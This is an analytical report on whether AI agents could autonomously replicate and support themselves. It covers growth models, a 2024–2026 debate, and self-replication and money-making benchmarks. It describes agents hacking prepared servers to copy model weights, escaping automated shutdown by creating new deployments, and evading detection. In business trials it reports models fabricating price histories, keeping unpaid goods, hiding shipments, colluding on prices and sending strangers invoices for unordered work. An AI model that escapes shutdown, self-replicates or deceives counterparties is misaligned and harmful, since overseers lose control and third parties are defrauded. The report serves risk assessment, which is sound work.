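Suppose that, on average, an instance funds a copy every 20 days and lasts 30 days, so that λ = 1/20 and μ = 1/30. Each instance then produces an average of 1.5 copies over its life, but a single founder's line still dies out with probability (1/30)/(1/20), or two in three. The average population doubles every 42 days and reaches about 440 after a year, but almost no population would be close to that average. About two-thirds would have died out, and the rest would average about 1,300 instances.

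If ten founders start independently, the chance that all ten lines die out is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%. A model that many people download and set to work is therefore much more likely to leave survivors than one that escapes once.

These rates also imply how much profit each instance must make. If a new instance needs its own machine and a week's costs in reserve, its parent must save $3,360 in 20 days, or $168 a day. With its own costs at $480 a day, the parent must earn $648 a day. For a month's reserve, it must earn $1,200 a day. A larger reserve makes each copy more likely to survive but slows down the copying, so it is hard to improve λ and μ at the same time.

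The calculation assumes that instances disappear independently and that the rates never change, both of which are unlikely. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, and a cloud company that learns to recognise one copy can probably recognise many. In the example, the population grows about 4.5-fold in 90 days, so a coordinated sweep every 90 days that removed more than about 78% of the instances would stop the growth, even if λ stayed above μ between sweeps. A growing population would also attract more attention, and its instances would compete with each other for work. An early doubling time is therefore a poor predictor of the population's eventual size.

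### The 2024 debate about barriers

The 2024 forum debate was mainly about how large μ would be in practice. It began with *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024), which argued that people were paying too little attention to the threat, that a point of no return was approaching and that the world needed a non-proliferation treaty. Its economic argument was that copying can become exponential if renting a GPU costs a dollar an hour and an AI can reliably earn that much. The number of copies would probably level off, but the remaining population might be as hard to get rid of as an endemic virus.

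The main critic answered that such AIs would live at the edges of society, with people constantly trying to find them and shut them down. They would matter little if they stayed small, and to spend large sums they would have to deceive the police and anyone else who investigated them. The critic accepted that it might be hard to stop AIs from making money through crime, but thought it relatively easy to stop them from spending that money on computing power.

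Defenders of the threat model doubted that last step. GPUs are scattered around the world, and many sellers and rental companies do only minimal identity checks. One participant reported renting three eight-GPU machines the previous week without any check. Many countries would have to tighten their rules, and some might keep them loose to attract business. Another participant put the chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs at only about 60%, partly because the public might not care about AIs that caused no obvious harm.

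The strongest argument that AIs could support themselves was limited. The participant who made it argued that roughly human-level AIs might be difficult to eliminate completely, even if the world tried. He did not claim that they could obtain 5% of the world's GPUs. He expected the world to shut them out of most of the supply, and their position to worsen as new chips came under closer control. This is compatible with much of what the critic said, because a few thousand surviving instances would have only a tiny share of the world's computing power, even though their survival would be a failure of law enforcement.

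The critic also argued that, to remain important, rogue AIs would have to improve as fast as the leading developers with far less computing power, while those developers put millions of other models to work. One answer was that rogue AIs with good hacking skills could steal the developers' progress. Another was that governments might pause AI development because it had become too dangerous, and the rogue AIs could then continue and perhaps catch up. The critic replied that a world able to organise a pause could also restrict rogue AIs. A defender agreed that this would reduce the risk, but thought it might be considerably harder to cut the rogue AIs off entirely than to slow down the companies.

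Falling behind could hurt even a population that only wanted to survive. A commenter noted that ordinary companies would run the same kinds of agents for profit, and competition would push the price of the agents' work down towards the cost of computing power. A lawful rogue agent, which pays at least as much for its GPUs as those companies do, would then have no surplus, and λ would fall towards zero. This seems a more serious obstacle than having to match the leading laboratories, because it applies at every scale. It applies much less to an agent that steals its computing power or makes its money by fraud, so competition may drive out the lawful rogue agents first.

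When the argument resumed in 2026, a sceptic forecast that rogue agents would never control more than 1% of the computing power used to run AI models. Others replied that small models run on ordinary graphics cards, and that a population of agents that specialises in spreading doesn't have to match the leading models. The sceptic expected companies to use those leading models to secure their systems. A security professional thought this was optimistic. He estimated that at least two in three companies could not hold off a moderately skilled attacker for more than a few weeks, though he admitted that his clients were often companies already under attack. Neither side had a measurement of how long a rogue instance would last.

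The debaters came closest to agreement on how much skill an AI would need to support itself at a basic level. The critic first said that most humans could buy computing power and do similar tasks. A defender thought these tasks would take a decent but not amazing software engineer, and the critic conceded that this was probably right. A six-month research project requires far more skill than either estimate. Research ability on that scale becomes important if the AI has to improve itself to keep up with better-funded developers, but an AI could pay for its computing power for a long time without it.

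## How do models score on tests of self-replication?

In 2023, agents failed at most of the individual skills that self-replication requires. By the spring of 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could break into a deliberately vulnerable server and start a working copy of a language model there in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). This is fast progress, but mostly in technical work on machines that the researchers had prepared. The tests provide much less evidence about whether an agent could do the other things it would need to do, such as earn an income and keep its accounts open.

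### The 2023 pilot

In the pilot by Kinniment and colleagues, four agents each attempted the same twelve tasks once, for a total of 48 runs. Nine runs succeeded, on only four tasks: finding a password in a file system, making a phone call through an online service, listing the most-read BBC articles and looking up a figure on Wikipedia. Three more runs earned partial credit.

The agents did badly at anything closer to operating on their own. One created a Bitcoin wallet but got stuck trying to find its credentials. None managed to install a small language model on a rented server, even with an account already set up. Another agent had to make sure its own program would always restart after a crash. While testing its solution, it issued a command that would have shut the program down if the program had really been running on that machine.

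The researchers had chosen tasks they considered easier than ARA, so failure was strong evidence that these four agents were far from the threshold, but success would have been much weaker evidence that they were capable of ARA.

A critic in an online discussion of the paper objected that it measured what one set of agents did, when the important question was whether any agent could do the tasks with a reasonable number of tries and some help. He signed up for a public browsing agent he had never used before, and in about 20 minutes it found the email addresses of two people who had joined his former employer in the past seven months. All four agents in the pilot had failed a nearly identical task, which had a cutoff of six months. The critic thought a moderately technical person could piece together solutions to almost all twelve tasks from public models.

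The researchers replied that better agents were almost certainly possible. They had run each agent only once per task, with the model's randomness turned off, and had seen other agents solve or nearly solve one of the failed tasks. But they argued that completing pieces of a task is often very different from completing all of it alone. In earlier versions of the test, people had stepped in to fix problems that seemed trivial. Without that help, agents could get close to finishing and then fail because of a very small problem.

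The critic was right that elicitation matters for a risk assessment, and the pilot gave a hint of how much. The released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version, although nobody had trained it for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). But the researchers' answer also holds up, because an agent that needs a person to remove small obstacles can't yet run on its own.

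### Copying onto a prepared machine

Google DeepMind and OpenAI later tested their own models on sets of sub-tasks related to replication. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, a March 2025 study from Fudan University, Gemini 1.0, o1 and o3-mini could complete only a few of the key sub-tasks in those tests. The Fudan researchers instead tested the whole copying process. They gave each of 32 systems ten attempts to create a separate running copy of itself on another device, without telling it how. An attempt counted as a success if both the model and its agent program were running on that device and answering requests.

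Eleven of the systems replicated themselves. The success rate rose from 10% to 70% as model size grew from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters. The models that succeeded all averaged above 39 on LiveBench, a public test of general ability, but even the best of them ranked well below o1 and Gemini 1.0 on many public leaderboards.

It seems odd that weaker models succeeded where stronger ones had apparently failed. The Fudan researchers point out that the companies published few details of their agent programs, and that a model may show an ability in one setting but not in a slightly different one. Another likely reason is that the Fudan task was easier, because the study defines self-replication as copying onto a device the system can already access. For safety, the target was a Docker container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate computer, on the researchers' own server.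 One of the study's four milestones is called "resource acquisition", but it only requires getting past the login on that device.

After logging in, the agent has to move files, install software and start two programs to make the copy. A 14-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter is 28 gigabytes, which takes under four minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second. If something goes wrong, the agent usually gets an error message and can try again, and current models are suited to tasks with this kind of checkable feedback.

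Obtaining a machine is harder than copying a model onto one because it involves other people, either a rental company that wants payment or the owner of a stolen machine who wants it back. The agents in the Fudan tests faced neither problem because the researchers kept the container running for them. The Fudan result shows that even fairly small models can do the copying, which removes one possible obstacle to rogue replication. The researchers also recorded successes on targets with missing software, restricted network access or too little disk space, but none of these tests required an agent to obtain a computer that somebody else controlled.

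### From under 5% to over 60%

The UK's AI Security Institute built RepliBench to cover more of the process. It has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power and money, copying the model onto new machines, and keeping access to those machines. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the "know-your-customer" identity checks that financial companies use.

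Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. That sounds like near-mastery, but the measure is *pass@10*, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If attempts are independent, an agent has a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts when its success rate per attempt is above about 6.7%. An agent that fails fourteen times out of fifteen almost reaches 50%. Ten attempts are reasonable for installing software, but a bank is unlikely to let the same applicant fail an identity check nine times.

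According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on tasks from 11 of RepliBench's 20 families. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute's tests of ordinary software work show a similar rise. In late 2023, models almost never completed tasks that take a person an hour or more, but by mid-2025 they completed over 40% of them. These results don't show that skill at software work transfers to dealing with banks or customers, partly because RepliBench itself contains a lot of software work.

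On RepliBench, the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did best at obtaining computing power and money, and struggled more with copying themselves onto machines and keeping access. This is nearly the reverse of what real obstacles would suggest, since an agent without a legal identity should find it hardest to get money and accounts. The result is probably because a test can simplify an identity check far more than it can simplify installing a language model. Even in a laboratory, the installation has to work, but a simulated identity check can omit a fraud department's later review of the application.

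The AI Security Institute considers models unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, because they would have to complete several actions in a row without anyone noticing, and because the institute's test tasks are simplified versions of the real ones. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time.

### Escaping a shutdown

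Keeping access was one of the weak areas, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested a version of it more closely. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) rated self-replication risk as green, or manageable, for most models and yellow, which calls for stronger safeguards, for some reasoning models. In the updated edition, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) add a scenario in which something keeps shutting the agent down.

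The agent runs as a service on a cluster of computers, with instructions to keep the service available. An automated process keeps reducing the number of running instances. The obvious response, starting more instances in the same deployment (the group that the cluster manages together), fails because the process removes those too. The agent can escape only by creating a separate deployment that the process doesn't touch.

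Of 21 model variants, 18 started at least one new instance in some of their runs, but only seven ever escaped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped in 70% of its runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%. Qwen2.5-72B started new instances in 80% of its runs but never escaped, because it kept adding them to the shrinking deployment. Other agents built more than they needed. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet built a safe new deployment, then built another because the old one was still losing instances.

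The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed in a similar way, continuing with an approach despite new evidence against it. Recognising that a strategy has failed is part of the definition of ARA, and it matters just as much in a long research project. But the models in the Shanghai test date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do considerably better.

An agent with a perfect score might still be unable to resist people who wanted to stop it. The automated process repeats the same action and never looks for the new deployment. The agent also has permission to create deployments and pays nothing for them. A human administrator who saw an unexplained copy of the service could delete it and withdraw the agent's permission.

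### Breaking in and copying in one run

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested hacking and copying in a single task. An agent received one prompt and no human help during the run. It had to find a weakness in a web application, use it to take control of the server, install a model and an agent program there, and get the model to answer requests.

Agents built on Qwen models, which are open-weight, copied their own weights. Agents built on Claude and GPT models couldn't, because their weights stay on the companies' machines, so they copied a Qwen model instead. When Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, it had therefore copied a different, weaker model. The percentages below exclude runs in which the model refused.

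| Model behind the agent | Took full control of the server | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time and produced one in 33% of the remaining runs. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's rate falls to 15% and Opus 4.6's to about 73%.

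Claude Opus 4 took control of the server in all 36 of its runs, but transferred the weights in only eight and got the model to respond in two. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 raised the success rate from 6% to 81%. Opus 4 could already break into these servers every time, so the improvement came from the later steps. Transferring a large model, installing the software that runs it and finding out why it doesn't respond are routine jobs in machine-learning research. The improvement is therefore some of the best evidence that research engineering contributes to self-replication in the narrow sense.

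Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, runs on a single GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day, compared with $480 a day for the eight-GPU machine in the earlier example. In one run, the researchers started the model on a rented machine in Canada and let it continue by itself. It copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy attacking the next target. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped the experiment.

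One completed chain shows that repeated self-replication is possible, but not how often it would succeed. If the model succeeded 33% of the time at each step, it would complete three steps in a row about 4% of the time. In separate trials, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19% of the time on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. The targets had different weaknesses, so the decline does not necessarily mean that later copies were less capable.

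The researchers made the targets easy. Each had a single known type of weakness, no defensive software, and login details stored where an intruder could find them. The prompt gave the target's address, and the target already had GPUs powerful enough to run the model. According to Air and colleagues, the main bottleneck outside the test would probably be finding GPU servers that an agent can reach and break into.

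Security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly" in comments to The Guardian, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He expected much less frightening results on a company network with even moderate monitoring, because sending 100 gigabytes to every newly hacked machine would attract attention. The larger Qwen model in this experiment takes up about 119 gigabytes, so his objection applies to it.

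Air and colleagues acknowledge that large transfers and unusual GPU use are visible. They answer that both are routine wherever people run AI models, and that making a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically need days to detect an intrusion. Each side is probably right about a different kind of network. An ordinary office would notice the transfer but has few machines that could run the model. A company that rents out GPUs has the machines and moves large files all day, but an intruder that keeps a GPU busy is using capacity that customers pay for. The experiment doesn't show which effect is stronger, because nobody was monitoring the targets.

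Its scores may also understate the models' technical ability. The researchers did not train any model for the task or tune its agent program. When agents failed during the copying, it was usually because they ran out of room in their working memory or a transfer timed out. Qwen3.5-122B was supposed to hand the copying to a second agent, but in half of the runs where it had taken control of the server, the second agent never started. Better software could fix some of these failures without a better model. Stronger models have since appeared, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

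### What the tests leave out

Most of these suites divide replication into short tasks and score each one separately. Every task starts from a clean state, so a mistake in one can't affect the next. For example, an agent that opened an account under a careless false name would still get full marks for renting a server with a different, valid account. The Palisade experiment joins the steps, but it ends as soon as the copy answers a request.

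Few of the tests include any opposition to the model. The Fudan researchers told some systems to avoid shutdown and recorded some successes. The Shanghai test includes an automated process that follows a fixed routine. A real cloud company can tighten its checks after a failed attempt, but researchers reset the test environment, so the next attempt is just as easy.

The tests are also much shorter than the time a self-supporting agent would have to run. The Fudan researchers gave their largest models two hours, and Palisade's whole chain took less than three, while a month has about 720. No suite measures how long a copy would last before its money ran out or somebody removed it, so the disappearance rate μ in the growth model is unknown.

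These tests measure only a small part of what determines λ, the rate at which an instance sets up new ones. In the earlier example, an instance needed 20 days, or 480 hours, to save enough for another machine. Copying takes an hour at most, so even instant copying would shorten that cycle by only about 0.2%. For an agent that pays for its machines, λ therefore depends almost entirely on how much money it can earn. An agent that steals its machines doesn't have to save, but its λ would depend mainly on how quickly it could find suitable servers, which Palisade did not test.

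## Can models earn money when told to?

In the spring of 2026, METR gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000 and four days of internet access, and told it to make as much money as possible. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), it made nothing in any of four runs.

Telling a model to earn money gives cleaner evidence of its ability than most tests, because the result doesn't depend on whether the model would have tried by itself. The model's inclinations can still affect the result. If it won't defraud people even when told to earn as much as it can, the test measures only what it can earn honestly.

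Four runs are also too few to establish much. If each run has a probability p of earning something, the chance of four failures is (1 − p)⁴, which falls below 5% only when p is above 53%. The result is compatible with a model that earns something in half of its attempts. Four days is a short time to find a customer and get paid, and an agent with no way to take payments would earn nothing however good its idea was. The deadline was still somewhat realistic, because $5,000 would rent the eight-GPU machine in the earlier example for about ten days at $480 a day. An agent paying its own rent would have had less than a week left after the four days.

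### A simulated vending machine

The same model does well in a simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The model starts with $500, searches for suppliers, orders by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. The model's score is its final bank balance. Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937, which put it third on the leaderboard in September 2026.

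Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three newer models that month. The right-hand column below shows average daily profit over 365 days, after subtracting the starting $500.

| Model | Average final balance | Profit per simulated day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $41 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $29 |
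| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $21 |

These profits would roughly cover one agent's $24 share of a GPU machine with twenty users, but less than a tenth of the whole machine's cost. The scores leave out the cost of running the model, which writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a simulated year. The benchmark's designers estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000, far more than the models made.

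Opus 4.7 probably did much better here than in METR's trial because the simulation provides most of a business. A fictional employer supplies the machine, the site and the idea of selling snacks. Customers turn up in numbers that depend on the price, the weather and the day of the week. METR's agent had to decide what to sell and find buyers. The difference in time also matters, because a vending agent might still be waiting for its first delivery four days into the simulated year.

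When GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 competed by running vending machines at the same location, their average balances were 27%, 25% and 12% lower than when each ran alone. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an earlier contest in which the models could email each other. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

Some of the profit also comes from behaviour that might be costly outside a simulation, where a supplier could stop delivering or sue. Opus 5.5 invented price histories when it bargained, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from suppliers.

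Recognising the test can also lower a model's score. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th. The model recognised that it was in a test and recalled from the published paper that each product had a reference price and a fixed sensitivity to price changes. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and ordered too little to get wholesale prices. Its low rank is therefore weak evidence that it is worse at business than the eleven models above it.

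CEO-Bench, a simulation from Princeton University, is harder to profit from. A model runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising and funds research, and the damage from a bad decision may appear only weeks later, when customers cancel. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that most models went broke and that a simple set of rules with no AI beat nearly all the models.

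### Shops with real customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs had already tried the vending business with real goods in 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a kiosk in a San Francisco office for about a month, managing stock and prices and taking requests through the office's chat program. etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026) reports that the model kept giving discounts and at one point became confused about its own identity.

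According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the first phase lost money because mistakes and exploitable discounts added up. A second phase went better, but it combined a newer model with revised instructions, more tools and new roles, so the improvement can't be credited to the model alone.

Customers could still ruin the business. In December 2025, Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal put two AI agents in charge of a kiosk at the newspaper's offices, one to run it and the other to act as chief executive. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the business started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke despite having the AI chief executive.

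Andon Labs later put an AI in charge of a whole shop in San Francisco. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

Newer models make only some of these errors. Being too trusting seems to have changed the most. GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, paid a simulated supplier before it had the details of the order, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. It also paid $2.40 for a can of soda. The models of September 2026 bargain so hard that they deceive their suppliers, and Fable 5.2 was too suspicious. Poor planning and a weak sense of what a business needs have been more persistent, at least in the San Francisco shop. The office kiosks had customers nearby, so their results don't show whether a model can find customers.

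### Starting a business

In July 2026, Bottleneck Labs, a group that experiments with AI-run companies, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a working business to run for 24 hours. The business was an iPhone diary app for people with irritable bowel syndrome. According to Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, users rose from 61 to 66, the balance fell from $350 to $250.50, and the business made no new revenue.

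The model inspected the company's figures, found several weak points in the code and made some useful changes. It then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. Of all the trials, this one shows the contrast between engineering and selling most clearly, because both took place in a single run.

The model's prompt specified that unspent money would count for nothing, so spending $100 was not a sign of poor judgment. The team also arranged the App Store permissions beforehand so that Apple's human reviewers wouldn't delay the run (褚, 2026, *GPT-5.6当老板*), whereas an agent on its own would have to get through that review.

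Bottleneck Labs then repeated the experiment with seven leading models, this time without an existing business (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). Each model was told to make as much money as it could in 72 hours. It had $300, an unlocked computer, an email address, a bank account and an account with the payment company Stripe.

None of the agents earned anything from a customer. Together they spent about $360 on their businesses and $2,833 on running the models. Running the models cost about $135 per agent per day, so a business would have needed at least that much daily income to break even.

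When the agents lacked customers, they usually sent more messages, 2,797 emails in all. Grok 4.5 sent unwanted offers to job seekers until one complained publicly. Qwen 3.8 offered to check software projects for faults. When email services blocked it, it sent strangers 50 invoices, worth $12,350, for work they had not ordered. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that the invoices were a legitimate way to sell. Muse 1.2 ordered 6,000 fake page views and then did nothing for more than 50 hours.

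The Qwen run earned no revenue partly because Bottleneck Labs stopped it and cancelled the invoices. The invoices averaged $247, and two payments would have covered an average agent's running costs. The trial is therefore weak evidence on whether a less closely watched agent could support itself through fraud, though Qwen's email accounts did not last through three days of this behaviour.

The most recent trial with real money, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, also asked models to invent their own businesses. All 15 businesses lost money. Ten made no sales, and the other five made 12 in total. A company selling funeral programmes lost the most, $503, and made two sales.

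SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), an AI-written summary from early December, says the businesses ran for 77 hours with $1,000 each. It reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which avoided advertising and sold nothing, lost $89 on average, while Claude Fable 5.2 lost $203 on average and took in $698 in total. If those figures are right, the five Claude businesses spent about $1,700 to bring in about $700. The figures may be unreliable, because SnipVote reports revenue only for Claude, while Andon Labs lists a sale by one of the Gemini businesses.

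Fable 5.2 earned the most revenue, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best on profit. Fable's result is probably more relevant to an agent's prospects, because Astra saved money by doing nothing, while Fable found a few paying strangers within days. That is a step towards an income. But the published losses almost certainly exclude model costs, since one business lost only $18, which would hardly pay for 77 hours of a leading model.

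### Freelance work

An agent doing freelance work doesn't have to invent a business, because the client specifies the task. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tests agents on 240 projects that professional freelancers completed in fields such as animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Each agent receives the original brief and files. Human graders compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

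The best agent at publication passed about six of the projects, or 2.5%. That figure is more than a year old and predates the models in the 2026 trials, so it can't be used to estimate what current models could do.

The pass rate doesn't measure income either, because the index leaves out finding a client, agreeing on a price and collecting the payment. An agent that satisfied one client in four would do ten times as well as that first result, but the other three would still have reason to leave a bad review or ask for a refund. On a marketplace that ranks sellers by reputation, the agent might not keep its account long enough to benefit from the good jobs.

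### Work that a computer can check

Results are quite different when an agent can tell immediately whether it has succeeded. In December 2025, Anthropic published a study of agents that searched for exploitable flaws in blockchain smart contracts. All the tests ran on simulated copies, so no one lost money.

The study's best-known figure is the $4.6 million that models stole in simulation. That money came from contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended, so every target was known to have a flaw. The agents also searched 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. They found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in the simulation, and running GPT-5 over the whole set cost $3,476. That leaves a profit of $218, or about 6% of the cost.

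The second result is much better evidence about whether an agent could support itself, because an agent looking for income has to pay for all its unsuccessful searches. A cheaper or more capable model would increase the margin, but other people searching the same contracts would reduce it. The money would also be stolen, so the agent would still need a way to keep and spend it.

Models can do some checkable work for far less than human labour would cost. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) reports that the MirrorCode run in which Opus 4.7 rebuilt a program cost $251. At METR's assumed wage, human labour for the same job would have cost between $12,000 and $102,000. However, nobody had ordered the program, and the original already existed. An agent would earn income from such work only if it found someone who needed it done.

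Even guaranteed payment for correct answers doesn't ensure a profit. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) built simulated economies in which each of six agents paid 3 units of "energy" a day, plus 0.08 units for each call to the model. The agents could earn energy by solving cybersecurity puzzles, which a program checked. Across 12 of these economies, they solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units. Their 18,349 calls and 791 agent-days of daily charges would have cost about 3,840 units, about four times what they earned.

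The agents ran mainly on their starting energy. Model calls alone used about 1,470 units, more than the agents earned, even though they didn't have to find customers and 70% of their submitted answers were correct. The researchers chose the prices, so the ratio of energy earned to energy used isn't evidence about real markets.

Trading also needs no customers, and gains and losses show up quickly, but they are a poor guide to skill because luck can outweigh judgment for months. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026), private investors who let agents trade for them have mostly been disappointed. One software engineer spent two and a half weeks teaching Claude his approach, and after further adjustments his agent gained about 7% in 30 days, while the S&P 500 rose about 4.5%. Even if an agent could repeat that 7% gain every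 month, it would need about $206,000 in capital to pay for a $480-a-day machine.

### Profit, and whose accounts

The trials measure different things, and people supplied a large part of the business in all of them.

| Trial | Money | What it measured | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's four runs | Real | Money made | $5,000 and internet access |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Simulated | Final balance, without model costs | $500, a machine, a site and simulated customers |
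| Project Vend | Real | Business results | A kiosk in an office full of customers |
| Bottleneck Labs, seven models | Real | Revenue and spending, with model costs | $300 each, computers, and bank, payment and email accounts |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | Real | Sales and profit | Starting capital |
| Remote Labor Index | None | Share of projects a client would accept | A brief, files and an implied client |
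| Smart-contract study | Simulated | Takings, with model costs alongside | A list of targets and a safe copy of the blockchain |

Most of these trials leave out the cost of running the model, so a positive score would not show that an agent could cover its own expenses. Vending-Bench 2, for example, counts the cost of snacks but not of the model. The Bottleneck Labs trial and the smart-contract study include both model costs and revenue. In the first, the agents had $2,833 in model costs and no revenue. In the second, GPT-5's simulated thefts brought in roughly as much as the model cost to run.

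An agent that became profitable through a bank account in someone else's name would still be at Level 1 on the ladder in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. But the borrowed accounts make the failures more informative. Bottleneck Labs' agents had already got past the banks and payment companies that many people expect to be the main barrier, and they still couldn't find a customer willing to pay.

These failures come from trials of honest or semi-honest business that lasted one to four days. No trial gave an agent several months to build a reputation, and when one agent turned to false invoices, the researchers stopped it. The same models could therefore do better in a longer trial or under an operator who tolerated fraud.

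## Which research skills carry over to acquiring resources?

The models that failed to find customers in the business trials could already complete days of technical work without help, so that skill did little to help them make sales. Models are much better at breaking into computer networks, another way to acquire resources. The difference seems to depend on whether an agent can quickly tell if an attempt has worked, and whether it can fail without serious consequences and try again.

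### The case for transfer

A project that takes months is hard mainly because its parts depend on each other. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could divide them. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair uncovers a new problem that only someone who knows what has already been tried can understand.

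An agent that completes a six-month machine-learning project has to plan ahead, divide a limited budget, notice when an approach isn't working and replace it. An agent that supports itself needs the same four skills. It has to line up new income before the old source ends, decide how much money to hold in reserve, and notice when a cloud company closes its account and find another provider. These skills aren't specific to machine learning, so if models learn them in a general form, long research projects also prepare them for almost any other long task.

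The other argument for transfer is that models have improved in many domains at once. In 2025, METR applied its time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks to check whether progress was similar outside its own tasks. On software, maths contests and science questions, the 50% horizons ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more and were doubling every two to six months. On tests of using websites and desktop programs, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software, which METR measured differently, grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain.

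If skill in two domains doubles at the same rate, the weaker one stays a fixed time behind. A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years at four months each. An agent's skill at handling banks and marketplaces might then trail its research skill by about that long. But if the weaker domain improved as slowly as self-driving, it would need more than nine years to reach the stronger one's current level.

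METR's comparison can't show which of these is more likely for resource acquisition, because none of the benchmarks tested selling, negotiating or dealing with an opponent. METR also had too few short-horizon domains to tell whether they catch up or stagnate. It expected every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field, because benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score and easy for developers to train on.

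METR still cited this comparison on its time-horizon page after a May 2026 update. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured another domain, cybersecurity. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, as of February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models completed 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks over the same period. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the cyber trend.

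These rates are very close, as we would expect if either software skill transfers to cybersecurity, a closely related field, or developers train their models on both. A less expected result in METR's comparison was that pay had no significant relation to whether OpenAI's o1 could do a job in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming work. So even within programming, a longer time horizon doesn't directly lead to a higher income.

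### The case against

METR's main findings against transfer come from early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR tested them on four of its own benchmarks, two others and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR reports that when progress was easy to verify, the agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as rebuilding existing programs, finding security flaws and making programs run faster. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries.

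According to METR's full report, quoted by 80,000 Hours, agents are weak in areas that make "hill-climbing difficult or risky." Hill-climbing means improving by repeated trial, which needs checkable feedback. Where this was hard, agents often made critical errors of judgment that a competent human would probably have avoided. They also made obvious mistakes when METR tested whether they could evade oversight.

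Training is a likely reason for the pattern. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A model therefore gets far more practice at work that allows hill-climbing.

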